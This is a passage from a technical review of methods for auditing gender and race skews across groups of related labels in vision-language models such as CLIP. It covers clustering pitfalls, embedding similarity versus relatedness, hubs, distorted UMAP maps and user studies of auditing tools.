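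Many of the topics are near-duplicates, such as "basketball" and "basketball equipment", so Girrbach and colleagues clustered them. The scores changed with the clustering, so they used 20 similarity thresholds between 0.8 and 0.95 instead of one, and required every pair of topics in a cluster to exceed the threshold. They scored each cluster, gave its score to every topic in it, and added up each topic's scores across the 20 clusterings. They also averaged the results over 24 sparse autoencoders with different settings.

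An auditor could borrow this approach. Repeating the selection with many thresholds and keeping the groups that score highly at all of them makes the result depend less on any one setting. Pooling similar labels also helps when each has few pictures.

But these scores can't show whether similar topics share a skew, because topics with similar embeddings tend to match the same features and fall into the same clusters, which gives them similar scores. For East Asian men, the 20 highest-scoring topics include "martial arts" (1.08), "mixed martial arts" (1.05) and "sombo", a martial art (1.00). If one fighting sport had a very different skew, its score might not reflect the difference. The matching can also go wrong. "Java (programming language)" scored highly for Southeast Asian people because it stood in for the island of Java, and Girrbach and colleagues discarded it.

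### What averages hide

Hamidieh and colleagues also measured how evenly the 100 faces most similar to each caption were divided between women and men. They used normalised entropy, which is 1 for an even split and 0 when all the faces have the same gender. When they averaged the scores for each type of word, occupations had the most uneven splits by a large margin.

That does not make occupations a family, because normalised entropy measures the size of a gender skew but not its direction. A result with 90 men and 10 women has the same value, 0.47, as one with 10 men and 90 women. A type in which half the words retrieve mostly men and half retrieve mostly women can therefore look as skewed as one in which every word retrieves mostly men.

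Averages that keep the direction of each skew have the opposite problem, because skews towards men and towards women cancel out. Hall, Gustafson and colleagues (2023) found this in *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Gender-based Disparities*, which tested CLIP and two models that use it, one for detecting objects and one for labelling each pixel of a picture. They used 25,215 pictures with human-made labels for 408 kinds of object, and compared how accurately a model recognised each kind in pictures of men and in pictures of women. The differences were large for many objects, but the average over all the objects masked them. Neckties, for example, were easier for the models to recognise in pictures of men.

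These are gaps in accuracy, not association gaps. A model could recognise boxing gloves equally well on women and men even if most people wearing them were men. But with both kinds of gap, opposite directions cancel out in an average. The ten invented labels from the earlier example have an average association gap of 0.034, but the average size of their gaps, ignoring direction, is 0.154. The six fighting labels average 0.152, which doesn't show that "kickboxing" leans slightly towards women. An auditor who reports an average for a cluster should also report how many labels lean each way.

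Hall and colleagues repeated the comparison on a second dataset, matching objects by name. For 20 objects with CLIP and 15 with the object detector, accuracy differed by more than five points in the same direction in both datasets, so these gaps are unlikely to be quirks of one dataset.

Some gaps nevertheless have causes that would not extend to related labels. In the first dataset, annotators had also applied the necktie label to halter swimsuits, which tie at the neck. Hall and colleagues suggest that this may cause a model that detects ordinary neckties to do worse on pictures of women. Checking "suit" or "shirt" for the same problem would be of little use.

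### From embeddings to applications

Hall and colleagues also compared the direction of each object's accuracy gap with whether its name was closer to words for men or words for women in word2vec. They conclude that the two are aligned, but they show this by colouring the bars for the objects with the largest gaps and don't give a correlation. Like the clustering of the most gendered words, this provides little evidence about ordinary labels.

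In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) made a more precise comparison by testing whether bias measured in a model's embeddings predicts bias in its search results. In one experiment, they took 1,000 face pictures for each of six groups, such as Black women. For each picture, they calculated how much closer its embedding was to 25 very positive words than to 25 very negative ones. They then used the picture as a search query and retrieved the 500 most similar sentences. Each sentence contained one word from a list of about 20,000, and they averaged people's positivity ratings of those words. Finally, they correlated the two numbers across the pictures.

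Across 114 such analyses with three models, the average rank correlation was 0.83. This result seems to contradict earlier studies that Ghate and colleagues review. Some found only weak or inconsistent correlations between bias in embeddings and bias in applications, and another found that reducing bias in a language model before fine-tuning did little to prevent discriminatory results afterwards.

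The difference probably arises because researchers in the earlier studies fine-tuned the models for a task, so the models could learn new associations from the fine-tuning data. Ghate and colleagues used the models without fine-tuning them. Their searches rank results by the same similarities they used to calculate the bias, so a high correlation is much less surprising. They argue that the correlation is still not automatic, because it varied between groups. In one experiment with BLIP-2, it was 0.86 for white women but 0.51 for Asian men.

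If a photo library searches directly with CLIP embeddings, an auditor can use a label's skew in those embeddings as a reasonable first estimate of its skew in the results. If the developers have fine-tuned the model to assign labels, the auditor should measure the labels it assigns. Neither case justifies estimating a label's skew from a separate text embedding such as GloVe. The correlations also compare pictures or phrases, not a label with its neighbours.

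### Subtracting a shift common to all labels

Neighbouring labels can also lean the same way because nearly every label does. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) gives a clear example from OLMo 3, a language model whose developers have published its training data and versions from different stages of training. The researchers asked four of these versions to write stories about people in 15 occupations, using prompts that didn't state the person's gender. They then used another model to determine which gender each story assumed.

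The first version had learned only to continue text. In three later stages, the developers trained it on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The odds of a female character are the number of stories about women divided by the number about men. Compared with the first version, these odds were 2.31 times as high after the first stage, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. The confidence intervals for the three ratios overlap, so their ranking is uncertain, but all three are clearly above 1.

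The differences between occupations remained large. Across all versions, the odds of a female character were 8.21 times as high for secretaries as for artists, and 0.006 times as high for carpenters as for artists.

An invented example shows how such a shift could mislead an auditor. Suppose training multiplies the odds for every label by 3.14.

| Label | Women before | Women after | Log odds before | Log odds after |
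|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 90% | 97% | 2.20 | 3.34 |
| surgeon | 50% | 76% | 0.00 | 1.14 |
| engineer | 40% | 68% | −0.41 | 0.74 |
| carpenter | 5% | 14% | −2.94 | −1.80 |

After training, "nurse", "surgeon" and "engineer" all lean towards women, but "surgeon" is no more female compared with the other labels than it was before. An auditor who started from "nurse" might miss this and record a family of medical jobs. Subtracting 1.14, the logarithm of 3.14, from each of the new log odds reveals the mistake. Subtracting a fixed number of percentage points would not work, because the same shift in log odds adds 28 points for "engineer" but only 7 for "nurse".

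An auditor usually has only one version of a model, so they can't observe the shift directly. They can instead subtract the median log odds of all the labels or, for association gaps, the median gap. The median is safer than the average because a few extreme labels hardly affect it. Among Gadhia and colleagues' 15 occupations, "carpenter" and "mechanic" pull the average log odds down to −0.79 relative to "artist", while the median is −0.46.

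The labels used for the median should cover the whole label space. If an auditor calculated the median from crime words alone, subtracting it would remove the skew that those words share.

Gadhia and colleagues' statistical model assumes that each stage changes the odds by the same factor for every occupation, so it doesn't show that the shift was uniform. Other evidence suggests the shift was at least widespread. Even before the later stages, the model being tested overrepresented women in nearly all of 84 occupations, relative to US labour statistics. An auditor who used those statistics as the neutral point could start from almost any occupation and find the same skew in its neighbours.

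Some measures already remove part of a shift shared across labels. In LAION-400M, 42% of the detected people are men and 35% are women, so a label with 45% women among people of known gender is typical of the collection, although below half. The PMI gap adjusts for this difference in group size, unlike a raw share of women. Crime words skew towards men even relative to the collection. In pictures whose captions contain one of 63 crime words, the share of men was 57% higher than in the dataset as a whole.

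The finding for personality traits is less certain. Most of these labels lean towards men in CLIP, but so do many labels that appear equally often with women and men in the training pictures. Some of the lean could therefore come from CLIP's general tendency to associate labels with men.

The same caution applies to race in So-B-IT. Every political word was closer to other faces than to Black faces, for which the highest score was −0.07. But the model also retrieved few Black people for almost all the words about behaviour, so an auditor would have to subtract the typical score for Black faces across all the words before concluding that the political words form a family.

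The tests for shared skew differ in how they handle a shift common to the whole label set. Moran's I subtracts the average gap. The neighbour lift divides by the overall share of flagged labels, so if 90% of all labels lean towards women, a set of neighbours that all lean that way has a lift of only 1.11. Simply counting how many neighbours agree with the seed label does not correct for the shift.

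A shift shared across labels can itself be a problematic bias. A model that turns most people of unspecified gender into women, or into men, may need correcting even if no group of labels stands out. The auditor should report this as a finding about the whole model, because adding pictures for a few related labels would not remove it.

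## How labels that are not alike end up grouped together

A proposed family can be wrong in two ways. Its labels may differ in meaning, for example if "boxer", the dog breed, is grouped with the fighting sports. The auditor should remove such a label. Or the labels may be alike in meaning but differ in skew, as "kickboxing" and "boxing" do in the earlier example. In that case, the auditor should keep "kickboxing" in the family and record it as an exception.

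Measuring every candidate label's association gap reveals exceptions like "kickboxing" but can miss "boxer" when it refers to the dog breed. If most pictures labelled "boxer" happen to show men with their dogs, the label will have a similar gap to the others and seem to belong in the group. An auditor therefore has to check each label's meaning as well as its skew, and knowing how the wrong labels get into a group helps with this.

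### Related and opposite labels

Labels can be close in an embedding because they are related rather than similar. *SimLex-999* (Hill, Reichart and Korhonen, 2014) gives the example of cars and petrol, which people often mention together although they are nothing alike.

"Doctor" and "nurse" are close on both counts, since both are medical jobs and people do them in the same places. They can still be skewed toward opposite genders. "Nurse" occurs mostly near female words in Wikipedia, but Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) found in *Evaluating CLIP* that CLIP attached "doctor" disproportionately to men in pictures of members of the US Congress.

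For a long time, the standard tests of embeddings did not separate similarity from relatedness. In WordSim-353, a popular collection of rated word pairs, "coffee" and "cup" have a similarity of 6.8 out of 10, higher than "car" and "train". Raters were even told to count opposites as similar. Hill and colleagues built SimLex-999 to correct this by asking 500 native English speakers to rate 999 pairs for similarity alone. All the models they tested captured relatedness better than similarity, and most of the difficulty came from pairs that were strongly related but dissimilar, like "movie" and "theater".

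This difference is smaller in current models, but it remains. All seven models that Ranjan tested matched human ratings better on MEN, a test of relatedness, than on SimLex-999, even with the best prompt for each. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, the correlations were 0.86 on MEN and 0.65 on SimLex-999. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.71 on SimLex-999 for representations from a large language model, compared with 0.58 for the best older model in the same study.

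*Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter test on 659 word pairs that people had rated for both similarity and relatedness. Given single words without a prompt, text-embedding-3-large had a correlation of 0.35 with similarity and 0.18 with relatedness. The order reverses partly because this test defines relatedness more narrowly, requiring two things to play complementary roles, like coffee and a mug. "Hot" and "cold" share many contexts but don't play such roles. The cosine similarity of two labels therefore mixes similarity and relatedness, and an auditor can't tell from the number alone why the labels are close.

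Antonyms are a particular problem. *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections* (Luisto, 2026) quotes a definition of them as words that share all relevant properties but one. If that property is gender, as with "bridesmaid" and "groomsman", the labels' embeddings will be close, but their skews will almost certainly be opposite. "Hot" and "cold" differ in a property unrelated to gender, so their being antonyms gives no reason to expect different skews.

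Luisto found that synonym pairs and antonym pairs have much the same distribution of cosine similarities in embeddings ranging from word2vec to OpenAI's models. The embeddings do contain information that separates the two, since a small neural network trained on the differences between text-embedding-3-large vectors could tell them apart with about 85% accuracy on words that weren't in its training data. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) similarly concludes that language models represent opposites internally in ways that cosine similarity doesn't reveal.

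Raising the similarity threshold does not reliably keep opposites out of a group. In *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Tosun, Ezerceli and colleagues (2026) built a synonym collection from 15 million Turkish terms and warn that even a threshold of 0.85 often lets opposites through. They instead trained a classifier to distinguish synonyms, opposites and members of the same category, such as "cat" and "dog". Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 90%.

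An auditor can do the same on a small scale by noting how each candidate relates to the seed label. For example, "wrestling" is the same kind of thing as "boxing", "boxing glove" is equipment for it, and "groomsman" is the counterpart of "bridesmaid". A language model could make the first pass cheaply, since Tosun and colleagues paid about $65 for a model to label 827,000 pairs. The auditor can then report the skew separately for each kind of relation.

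### Words with several meanings

An embedding method that gives each word one list of numbers has to combine all the word's meanings in that list. Suppose "boxing" is (1, 0) and "terrier" is (0, 1), so their similarity is 0. If "boxer" is an equal mixture of the athlete and the dog, its embedding is (0.5, 0.5), and its similarity to both words is 0.71. An algorithm that builds clusters by linking neighbours could then join the fighting sports to the dog breeds. *From Word to Sense Embeddings* (2018) describes the same effect with "mouse", which pulls "rat" and "screen" towards each other.

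When a label has several meanings, one often dominates the text, and the embedding largely ignores the others. *On zero-shot recognition of generic objects* (2019) gives the example of "cairn", which can mean a pile of stones or a breed of terrier. Its nearest neighbours were words about stones and monuments, and it was far from any words about dogs. An auditor who looked up the neighbours of the dog label would therefore get words related to stones. Such labels are common. The same paper found that half of the words used as ImageNet labels also name another concept in WordNet, and that 38% of ImageNet classes share at least one word with another class.

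A word's meanings can also differ in bias. *Sense Embeddings are also Biased* (2022) tested embeddings that represent each meaning separately. For occupation words that can also be verbs, such as "nurse", the noun had a stronger gender bias than the verb. An ordinary word embedding has to give both the same score.

Multi-word labels cause a different problem if the auditor averages their word embeddings. The average for "hot dog" would lie somewhere between heat and pets. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) gives the example of "eager beaver", which a model could take for an impatient rodent if it combines the meanings of the two words. Embedding the whole phrase at once avoids the averaging, but a model can still take the phrase literally.

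Sometimes labels with different meanings are grouped together because their names are similar. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) points to the classes "maillot" and "maillot, tank suit". WordNet defines the first as tights for dancers or gymnasts and the second as a woman's one-piece bathing suit. Their names are nearly the same, so their embeddings are probably similar, but only the second is women's clothing by definition.

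An auditor can check for these problems by replacing each ambiguous label with a short definition and seeing whether its neighbours change. Evidence from image recognition suggests that this can make a large difference. *Semantically-Prompted Language Models Improve Visual Descriptions* (2023) studied two ImageNet classes that are both called "crane". A baseline method recognised 0% of the machines and 46% of the birds. Linking each class to its own WordNet entry and generating descriptions from that entry raised accuracy to 76% and 78%. Looking at a few pictures for each label also helps, because a definition is useful only if it matches what the dataset or model uses the label for.

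### Competing labels

Two labels can mean almost the same thing and still have opposite skews because a classifier has to choose between them. Suppose a model must assign exactly one label to each of 200 pictures of people boxing, 100 of men and 100 of women.

| Label assigned | Pictures of men | Pictures of women |
|---|---|---|
| boxing | 80 | 40 |
| kickboxing | 20 | 60 |
| Either label | 100 | 100 |

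The model applies "boxing" more often to men and "kickboxing" more often to women. These skews are linked, because when the model fails to label a picture of a woman boxing as "boxing", it always labels it "kickboxing". An auditor who searched for neighbours of "boxing" with the same skew would record "kickboxing" as an exception, and might conclude that the skew is limited to boxing. The model finds men and women equally often, and only the label it gives them differs.

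Agarwal and colleagues showed how much the choice of labels can affect a bias test. They had CLIP classify 10,000 face pictures from FairFace, using 14 labels for combinations of race and gender, three crime-related labels such as "thief", and four non-human labels such as "animal". They then added the label "child" and repeated the test. Among people aged 10 to 19, the share given a crime-related or non-human label fell from 29.5% to 14.7%. Among people over 70, for whom "child" is not a plausible alternative, it fell only from 10.4% to 9.4%. Only the label set changed, so an auditor comparing age groups would have found quite different skews depending on whether it included "child".

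This experiment shows that competition can change a skew, but it didn't test whether near-synonyms acquire opposite skews. Near-synonyms certainly do compete. *Improving Zero-shot Generalization and Robustness of Multi-modal Models* (2022) found that, for 25% of ImageNet test pictures, the correct label was among CLIP's top five but not first. CLIP labeled pictures of screws "metal nail", and it could choose "Asian elephant" over "tusker" because "tusker" doesn't contain the word "elephant". The paper did not compare pictures of different groups of people.

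Competition between labels is weaker if the model can assign several to each picture, but the results then depend on the threshold for assigning a label. In the Congress pictures, Agarwal and colleagues first required a probability of at least 4%. At that threshold, CLIP used "executive" and "military person" for men but not for women. When they lowered the threshold to 0.5%, CLIP used both labels for both genders, and the labels most typical of men became words for appearance, such as "suit" and "tie".

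An auditor can check for competition by merging the near-synonyms, counting the pictures that have any of them, and recalculating the gap. In the example above, the merged label has no skew. If the auditor can run the model, a more direct test is to remove one of the labels and repeat the classification.

### Hubs

Some points in an embedding space, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of very many others. Hubs become more common as the number of dimensions grows. *GICDM* (2026) measured hubs in several sets of image embeddings. In the least affected set, the 1% of pictures listed most often appeared in other pictures' lists of five nearest neighbours more than four times as often as the average picture. Without hubs, they would have appeared only slightly more than twice as often. In the same set, 10% of pictures never appeared in any list, compared with less than 1% without hubs.

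If the embeddings of 20,000 labels behaved in the same way, the 200 biggest hubs would each appear in more than 20 lists of five neighbours on average, and 2,000 labels would appear in none. A skewed hub could then appear in many supposed families that have little to do with each other. A search through neighbours would miss the 2,000 labels that appear in no list, however skewed they were, except for one used as the seed. These figures come from pictures, so the numbers for labels may differ, but *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) reviews studies that also found hubs in word and text embeddings.

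To check for hubs, the auditor can count how many lists each label appears in. A simple correction is to accept two labels as neighbours only if each is in the other's list. If a hub appears in 20 lists but its own list has only five places, it loses at least 15 of those links. This correction makes the search stricter but doesn't help with labels that appear in no list. For those, the auditor has to look up each label's own neighbours.

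A related problem affects the labels a model assigns. CLIP's picture embeddings and text embeddings lie in separate regions, and some users shift them towards each other in the hope of better results. Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, showed why this can go wrong. If x is a picture's embedding, t is a label's, and g is the average difference between pictures and texts, a shift of strength α changes their score to

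(x − αg) · (t + αg) = x · t + α(x · g) − α(g · t) − α²(g · g)

For a given picture, only the original score, x · t, and the term −α(g · t) depend on the label. The second term gives some labels a bonus on every picture, regardless of what it shows. In tests on ten image datasets with α = 0.5, labels with a larger bonus received more predictions, with an average rank correlation of 0.74. They also took more pictures away from the correct labels.

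Sato and colleagues distinguish these prediction hubs from hubs among neighbours, but both can mislead an auditor. If "boxing" has become a prediction hub, its gap comes partly from pictures of other activities. An auditor who has shifted the embeddings should compare the number of pictures for each label before and after the shift.

### Forced assignment and chains

The k-means algorithm puts every label in a cluster, which is why "teapot" ended up among the dance labels when the earlier example used two clusters. Any method that allows only one cluster per label has a similar problem with ambiguous labels. Tosun and colleagues give the example of the Turkish word "yüz", which means both "face" and "hundred". Whichever cluster it joins will be wrong for one of its meanings.

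The silhouette score, a popular check on clusters, compares a label's average distance to the rest of its own cluster, a, with its average distance to the nearest other cluster, b. The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two, and values near 1 suggest a good fit. But it doesn't show that "teapot" is misplaced among the dance labels. With the angle between two labels as the distance, "teapot" is far from the dance labels, at 61 degrees on average, but even further from the fighting labels, at 99 degrees. Its score is therefore 0.38, higher than the 0.32 for "dance" itself and the 0.06 for "gymnastics".

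Each label's similarity to its closest neighbour is a more useful measure. It is 0.59 for "teapot" and at least 0.98 for each of the other nine labels. The auditor can set a minimum similarity and leave any label below it unassigned.

That minimum would not prevent chains, in which each term is similar to the next but the first and last are very different. Tosun and colleagues describe a chain that runs from "hot" to "spicy" to "pain" to "depression". To stop such chains, they let a term join a cluster only if it is a synonym of more than 51% of the terms already there.

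A similar rule would break up the chain from "boxing" to "ballet" that DBSCAN formed at a radius of 0.97. "Boxing" and "ballet" are each within that radius of only two of the other eight labels in the cluster. However, a strict rule also splits broad but sensible groups, such as all the fighting sports.

### Distorted maps

An auditor who draws a cluster by hand relies on a two-dimensional map, which usually cannot show all the neighbours correctly. Suppose "sport" is close to six labels, such as "boxing", "chess" and "swimming", which are not close to each other. On a flat map, at most five points can lie within a given distance of "sport" while staying more than that distance from one another. The sixth label must be placed too far from "sport" or too close to one of the others. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) proves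 a general version of this. For nearly all possible patterns of neighbours, the number of dimensions needed to show them correctly grows with the logarithm of the number of points, so a two-dimensional map of a large collection will almost always get some of them wrong.

A map can also make weak clusters look strong. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows this for t-SNE, an older method with a similar purpose to UMAP. The paper uses the fact that adding the same constant to every squared distance doesn't change the t-SNE map. Suppose the squared distance is 1 within two clusters and 4 between them. Adding 100 gives 101 and 104, so the distances are about 10.0 and 10.2, and the clusters have almost disappeared. The t-SNE map still shows them as clearly as before. In the paper's experiments, t-SNE also often placed remote outliers inside clusters, which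 on a label map would make an unrelated label look like a member of a family.

The proof covers only t-SNE, but experiments have found false patterns in UMAP too. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) ran UMAP repeatedly on 31 datasets with its default settings. On one dataset, the number of visible clusters changed from run to run. On another, which was pure random noise, the maps were almost identical each time but showed meaningless dense and sparse areas. A cluster that appears in many runs can therefore still be false. They found that adding 1% or 5% noise to the data before each run, then taking each point's median position, reduced this problem without much loss of quality.

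Biology researchers use such maps to display thousands of cells, but they disagree about how useful the maps are. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argue that reducing hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two distorts the data so much that the maps do more harm than good in exploratory work. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reply that the maps lose distances but still preserve useful information about neighbours and classes. Their reply supports using a map in an audit to notice possible groups, but not to interpret the distances between them. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers and describe interpreting those distances as a common mistake.

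An auditor who has selected a region of the map should therefore look up each label's nearest neighbours in the full embeddings. If few of those neighbours are in the region, the label probably doesn't belong there. If many are elsewhere on the map, UMAP may have split a group. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) shows two UMAP runs with the same settings, and part of one class appears in the middle of another in only one of them.

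### The filter's selection effect

The tool that Bäuerle and colleagues built maps only the labels that have passed the skew filter, which would be a further problem even if the map were perfect. If the auditor filters for labels that lean strongly towards men, every cluster will lean strongly towards men, and similar labels without the skew will be missing from the map.

In an invented example, ten labels for musical instruments lie close together in the embedding space. An auditor keeps only those with an association gap of at least 0.20 towards men.

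| Label | Association gap | On the filtered map |
|---|---|---|
| electric guitar | 0.24 | yes |
| drum kit | 0.22 | yes |
| bass guitar | 0.21 | yes |
| trumpet | 0.04 | no |
| saxophone | 0.03 | no |
| piano | 0.01 | no |
| clarinet | −0.01 | no |
| cello | −0.02 | no |
| violin | −0.04 | no |
| flute | −0.12 | no |

Across all ten instrument labels, the average gap is 0.06 towards men and the median is 0.02. Six of the ten have hardly any skew, and "flute" leans towards women. But the map shows only three instruments, all with a strong lean towards men and an average gap of 0.22, so an auditor could easily conclude that instruments in general lean towards men. The real pattern seems to be about rock bands, which the auditor could discover only by seeing that the trumpet and the cello don't share it.

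The filter also changes the shape of the map. By default, UMAP works from each point's 15 nearest neighbours. If 400 of 20,000 labels pass the filter and skew is unrelated to meaning, a label that had 50 close neighbours keeps one of them on average. UMAP then has to fill the other 14 places with more distant labels, and may draw them all as one group.

This also affects the evidence for the tool. Bäuerle and colleagues report that participants in their user study successfully found similar labels with similar bias. Any group of similar labels on a map filtered by skew fits that description, so the result shows that people can use the map without establishing that the labels in each group fully share a skew.

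A filtered map is still useful. If boxing labels form a dense group among the 400 that passed, then several boxing labels do lean towards men. The auditor could check whether the groups are denser than expected by comparing the map with maps of 400 randomly chosen labels. But the filtered map doesn't show how many boxing labels failed the filter, and the auditor needs that number to work out what share of all boxing labels is skewed.

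To avoid this, the auditor should use the filter only to choose a seed label. They should then widen it to the full range of gaps, which brings all the labels back, and sort the table by similarity to the seed. Sorting while the filter is still on would list only the skewed neighbours.

### Checking a proposed family

Whatever the cause of a wrong grouping, it is useful to repeat the selection with a second embedding and see which candidates remain. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) compared older embeddings with those from large language models and found that they differ considerably in how close they place semantically related words, so the two lists of candidates will probably differ. A label that appears in only one list is worth checking more closely.

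Agreement between embeddings is weaker evidence than disagreement, because embeddings trained on similar text tend to have the same errors. For example, opposites were about as close as synonyms in both old and new models. A taxonomy provides a more independent check. In the test by Xiao and colleagues, a similarity score based on WordNet had a correlation of 0.62 with human ratings of similarity and −0.37 with ratings of relatedness, so using it would tend to exclude labels that are merely related.

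People can also test directly whether a group is meaningful by trying to pick out the one outsider among five labels. Chang and McKeown used this intruder test on their word clusters. In 20 independent attempts, random guessing would produce eight or more correct answers only about 3% of the time.

For an audit, the outsider should have the same skew as the group. Otherwise, people might pick out "ballet" from the fighting sports because of gender instead of the activity. To test a single doubtful label, such as "boxer", the auditor shows it with a typical picture next to four fighting sports. If most people pick it out, it doesn't belong. The participants should not see the association gaps, since a shared skew could lead them to think the labels are alike.

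Once the auditor has settled what the group means, they should report the spread of its skews, including the labels that don't fit. For the instruments, the report would give the median gap of 0.02, the range from −0.12 to 0.24, and the number of labels that lean clearly towards men (three of the ten). It should also list the image count for each label. If the auditor then proposes a narrower family, such as rock instruments, testing it on other labels that fit the description, such as "amplifier" or "keyboard", would be fairer than testing it on the three labels it was based on.

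## Auditors and companies acting on groups of labels

A well-checked family of labels is useful only if people draw the right conclusions from it. Researchers have seldom observed people drawing conclusions from one. Only one of the studies below used groups of labels, and the others concern tools that group people or pictures. Companies have also removed whole groups of related labels from their products, and journalists have tested some of the changed products.

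### A user study of the TensorBoard plugin

Bäuerle and colleagues tested their plugin on five software engineers and a project manager, none of whom had seen it before. Each session took about an hour. After a short introduction and a minute or two of exploring, the participants worked through a list of tasks while thinking aloud. The data were labels that a model had predicted for Open Images, with nPMI values for "male" and "female". Three participants looked for labels that leaned towards men and the other three for labels that leaned towards women.

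One task was to find labels with similar meanings and reason about whether their skews were alike. All six participants completed it, and the researchers report that this feature impressed participants most. One said, "We literally can't do it at the moment." This participant already knew that many labels for games and sports skewed towards men, but had no way to examine the problem properly.

The study did not measure whether the groups were correct, and filtering the map by skew made the task easy. The researchers had no control group working with spreadsheets and did not time anyone, so their conclusion that experts could save a lot of time comes from participants' comments. The sample was also so small that six successes out of six are compatible with a true success rate from 54% to 100%, at 95% confidence.

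Another task shows why completing a task is weak evidence. Participants compared two "model configurations" and found labels that were more skewed in one than the other. The description of the data suggests that they were random subsets of the same predictions, one with 60% and the other with 40%. If so, the differences were due to chance, yet everyone completed this task too.

A more informative study would give the plugin to half the participants and a spreadsheet to the other half, then measure every label in the families participants reported. It could also include a few groups of similar labels with mixed skews, to see whether participants notice the exceptions.

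### Finding similar groups of people

*FairVis* (Cabrera, Epperson and colleagues, 2019) presents a tool that groups data points instead of labels. Each data point is a table row describing a person, with columns such as age, sex and race. The tool uses k-means to cluster similar people, and users can sort the clusters by how badly a model performs on them. Users can also define a group themselves, such as Black women.

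Once users find a group with a problem, they can look up similar groups. For each column, the tool compares how the values are distributed in the two groups, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical. It adds up the divergences, and a smaller total means the groups are more alike. For two user-defined groups, this total is little more than a count of matching values, so the tool instead changes one or two values at a time and looks for the most surprising changes in performance.

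Cabrera and colleagues give two reasons for looking at similar groups. If the model performs very differently on two groups that differ in only one column, that column probably matters. If it performs equally badly on both, a broader group that ignores the column may have the same problem. The same reasoning applies to labels. If "kickboxing" lacks the skew found in "boxing", the auditor can look for a difference between the two labels' pictures that might explain why. If both labels have the skew, the auditor can check fighting sports more broadly.

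They did not test the tool on users, but describe two imaginary data scientists working with real data. One examines COMPAS, a system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and looks for groups in which it wrongly rates many people as risky. The rate of such errors is about 29% overall and 43% for Black men. She then finds a group she had not thought of among the suggested clusters. It contains 249 people, mostly white women charged with felonies, and its rate is 39%.

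That second finding is less certain than the first. Only about 137 of the 249 did not reoffend, so the rate has a standard error of about four percentage points. Also, the data scientist noticed the group because its rate was among the highest of many clusters, and some clusters will have high rates by chance. An auditor who picks the most skewed of several hundred label clusters has the same problem, and can address it by checking that cluster on pictures not used to choose it.

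Cabrera and colleagues left to future work whether the suggested groups match the ones users find important. Bäuerle and colleagues point out that this approach also needs attributes that collections with many labels often lack.

### Finding similar and contrasting pictures

Slyman, Kahng and Lee (2023) compared their tool, VLSlice, with a simpler one. VLSlice also groups pictures rather than labels, to reveal biases in CLIP. The user enters two captions, such as "A photo of a person" and "A photo of a CEO". The tool selects the pictures that best match the first caption (3,000 in the study) and ranks them by how well they match each caption. A picture's score is its percentile for "CEO" minus its percentile for "person". A picture at the 40th percentile for "person" and the 70th for "CEO" scores 0.30, which means CLIP associates it with CEOs more than its match to "person" would suggest.

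The tool then clusters the pictures by a combined distance:

distance = 0.95 × visual distance + 0.05 × difference in score

The second term makes the clustering slightly circular, because pictures with similar scores are more likely to end up together. Its effect is usually small. A score difference of 0.4 adds 0.02 to the distance, and the tool merges clusters up to an average distance of 0.2.

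Users collect pictures into a group, called a slice, and can ask for similar-looking clusters or for "counterfactual" clusters, which also look similar but have an average score in the opposite direction. In one example, a slice of people wearing glasses leaned towards "CEO", and the similar clusters contained more men with glasses. The counterfactual clusters contained women with glasses, who leaned the other way, so glasses alone did not explain the score.

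A tool for auditing labels could list the nearest neighbours of "boxing" that lean towards women alongside the nearest ones that lean towards men. This would show auditors exceptions they might not think to look for.

For the comparison, 22 people with experience in machine learning used either VLSlice or a plain list of pictures sorted by score. They had 15 minutes for each of two tasks, one on people and the word "CEO" and the other on houses and the word "nice". To measure coherence, annotators looked at up to eight pictures for each slice, including up to two outsiders, and tried to pick the outsiders out. A higher F1 score means they did this more accurately.

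| Task | Tool | Average pictures collected | Coherence (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, "CEO" | Sorted list | 107 | 0.42 |
| People, "CEO" | VLSlice | 141 | 0.59 |
| Houses, "nice" | Sorted list | 87 | 0.20 |
| Houses, "nice" | VLSlice | 211 | 0.46 |

Across both tasks, the improvements in size and coherence were statistically significant. The number of slices and the number of suitable pictures that participants missed did not differ significantly.

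People with the sorted list were still fairly confident, rating the coherence of their slices 5.1 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.6 for VLSlice. Many of them named a slice "formal wear" when it contained only men in suits. A participant using VLSlice made the same mistake at first, but the tool's suggestions helped him see that his slice was "men in suits", and he then looked for women's formal clothes separately. Auditors can make this mistake too, by giving a family of labels a name that covers more than the labels they measured.

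Slyman and colleagues did not check whether participants' conclusions about CLIP were right. They advise against using the tool to argue that a bias is absent, because CLIP itself selects the pictures and may leave out relevant ones.

### How often conclusions about a group are right

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) did check people's conclusions in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, but they studied errors in recognising objects, not demographic skews, and their groups again consist of pictures. They trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs, then ran two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, that look for groups of similar pictures on which a model often fails. For comparison, they drew pictures at random from the model's errors.

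Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 sets of 20 pictures. For each set, they described a type of picture on which they thought the model did badly, such as broccoli on pizza. The researchers looked for other pictures that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these pictures was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on pictures of the object in general. They found enough pictures to test 136 of the 180 descriptions.

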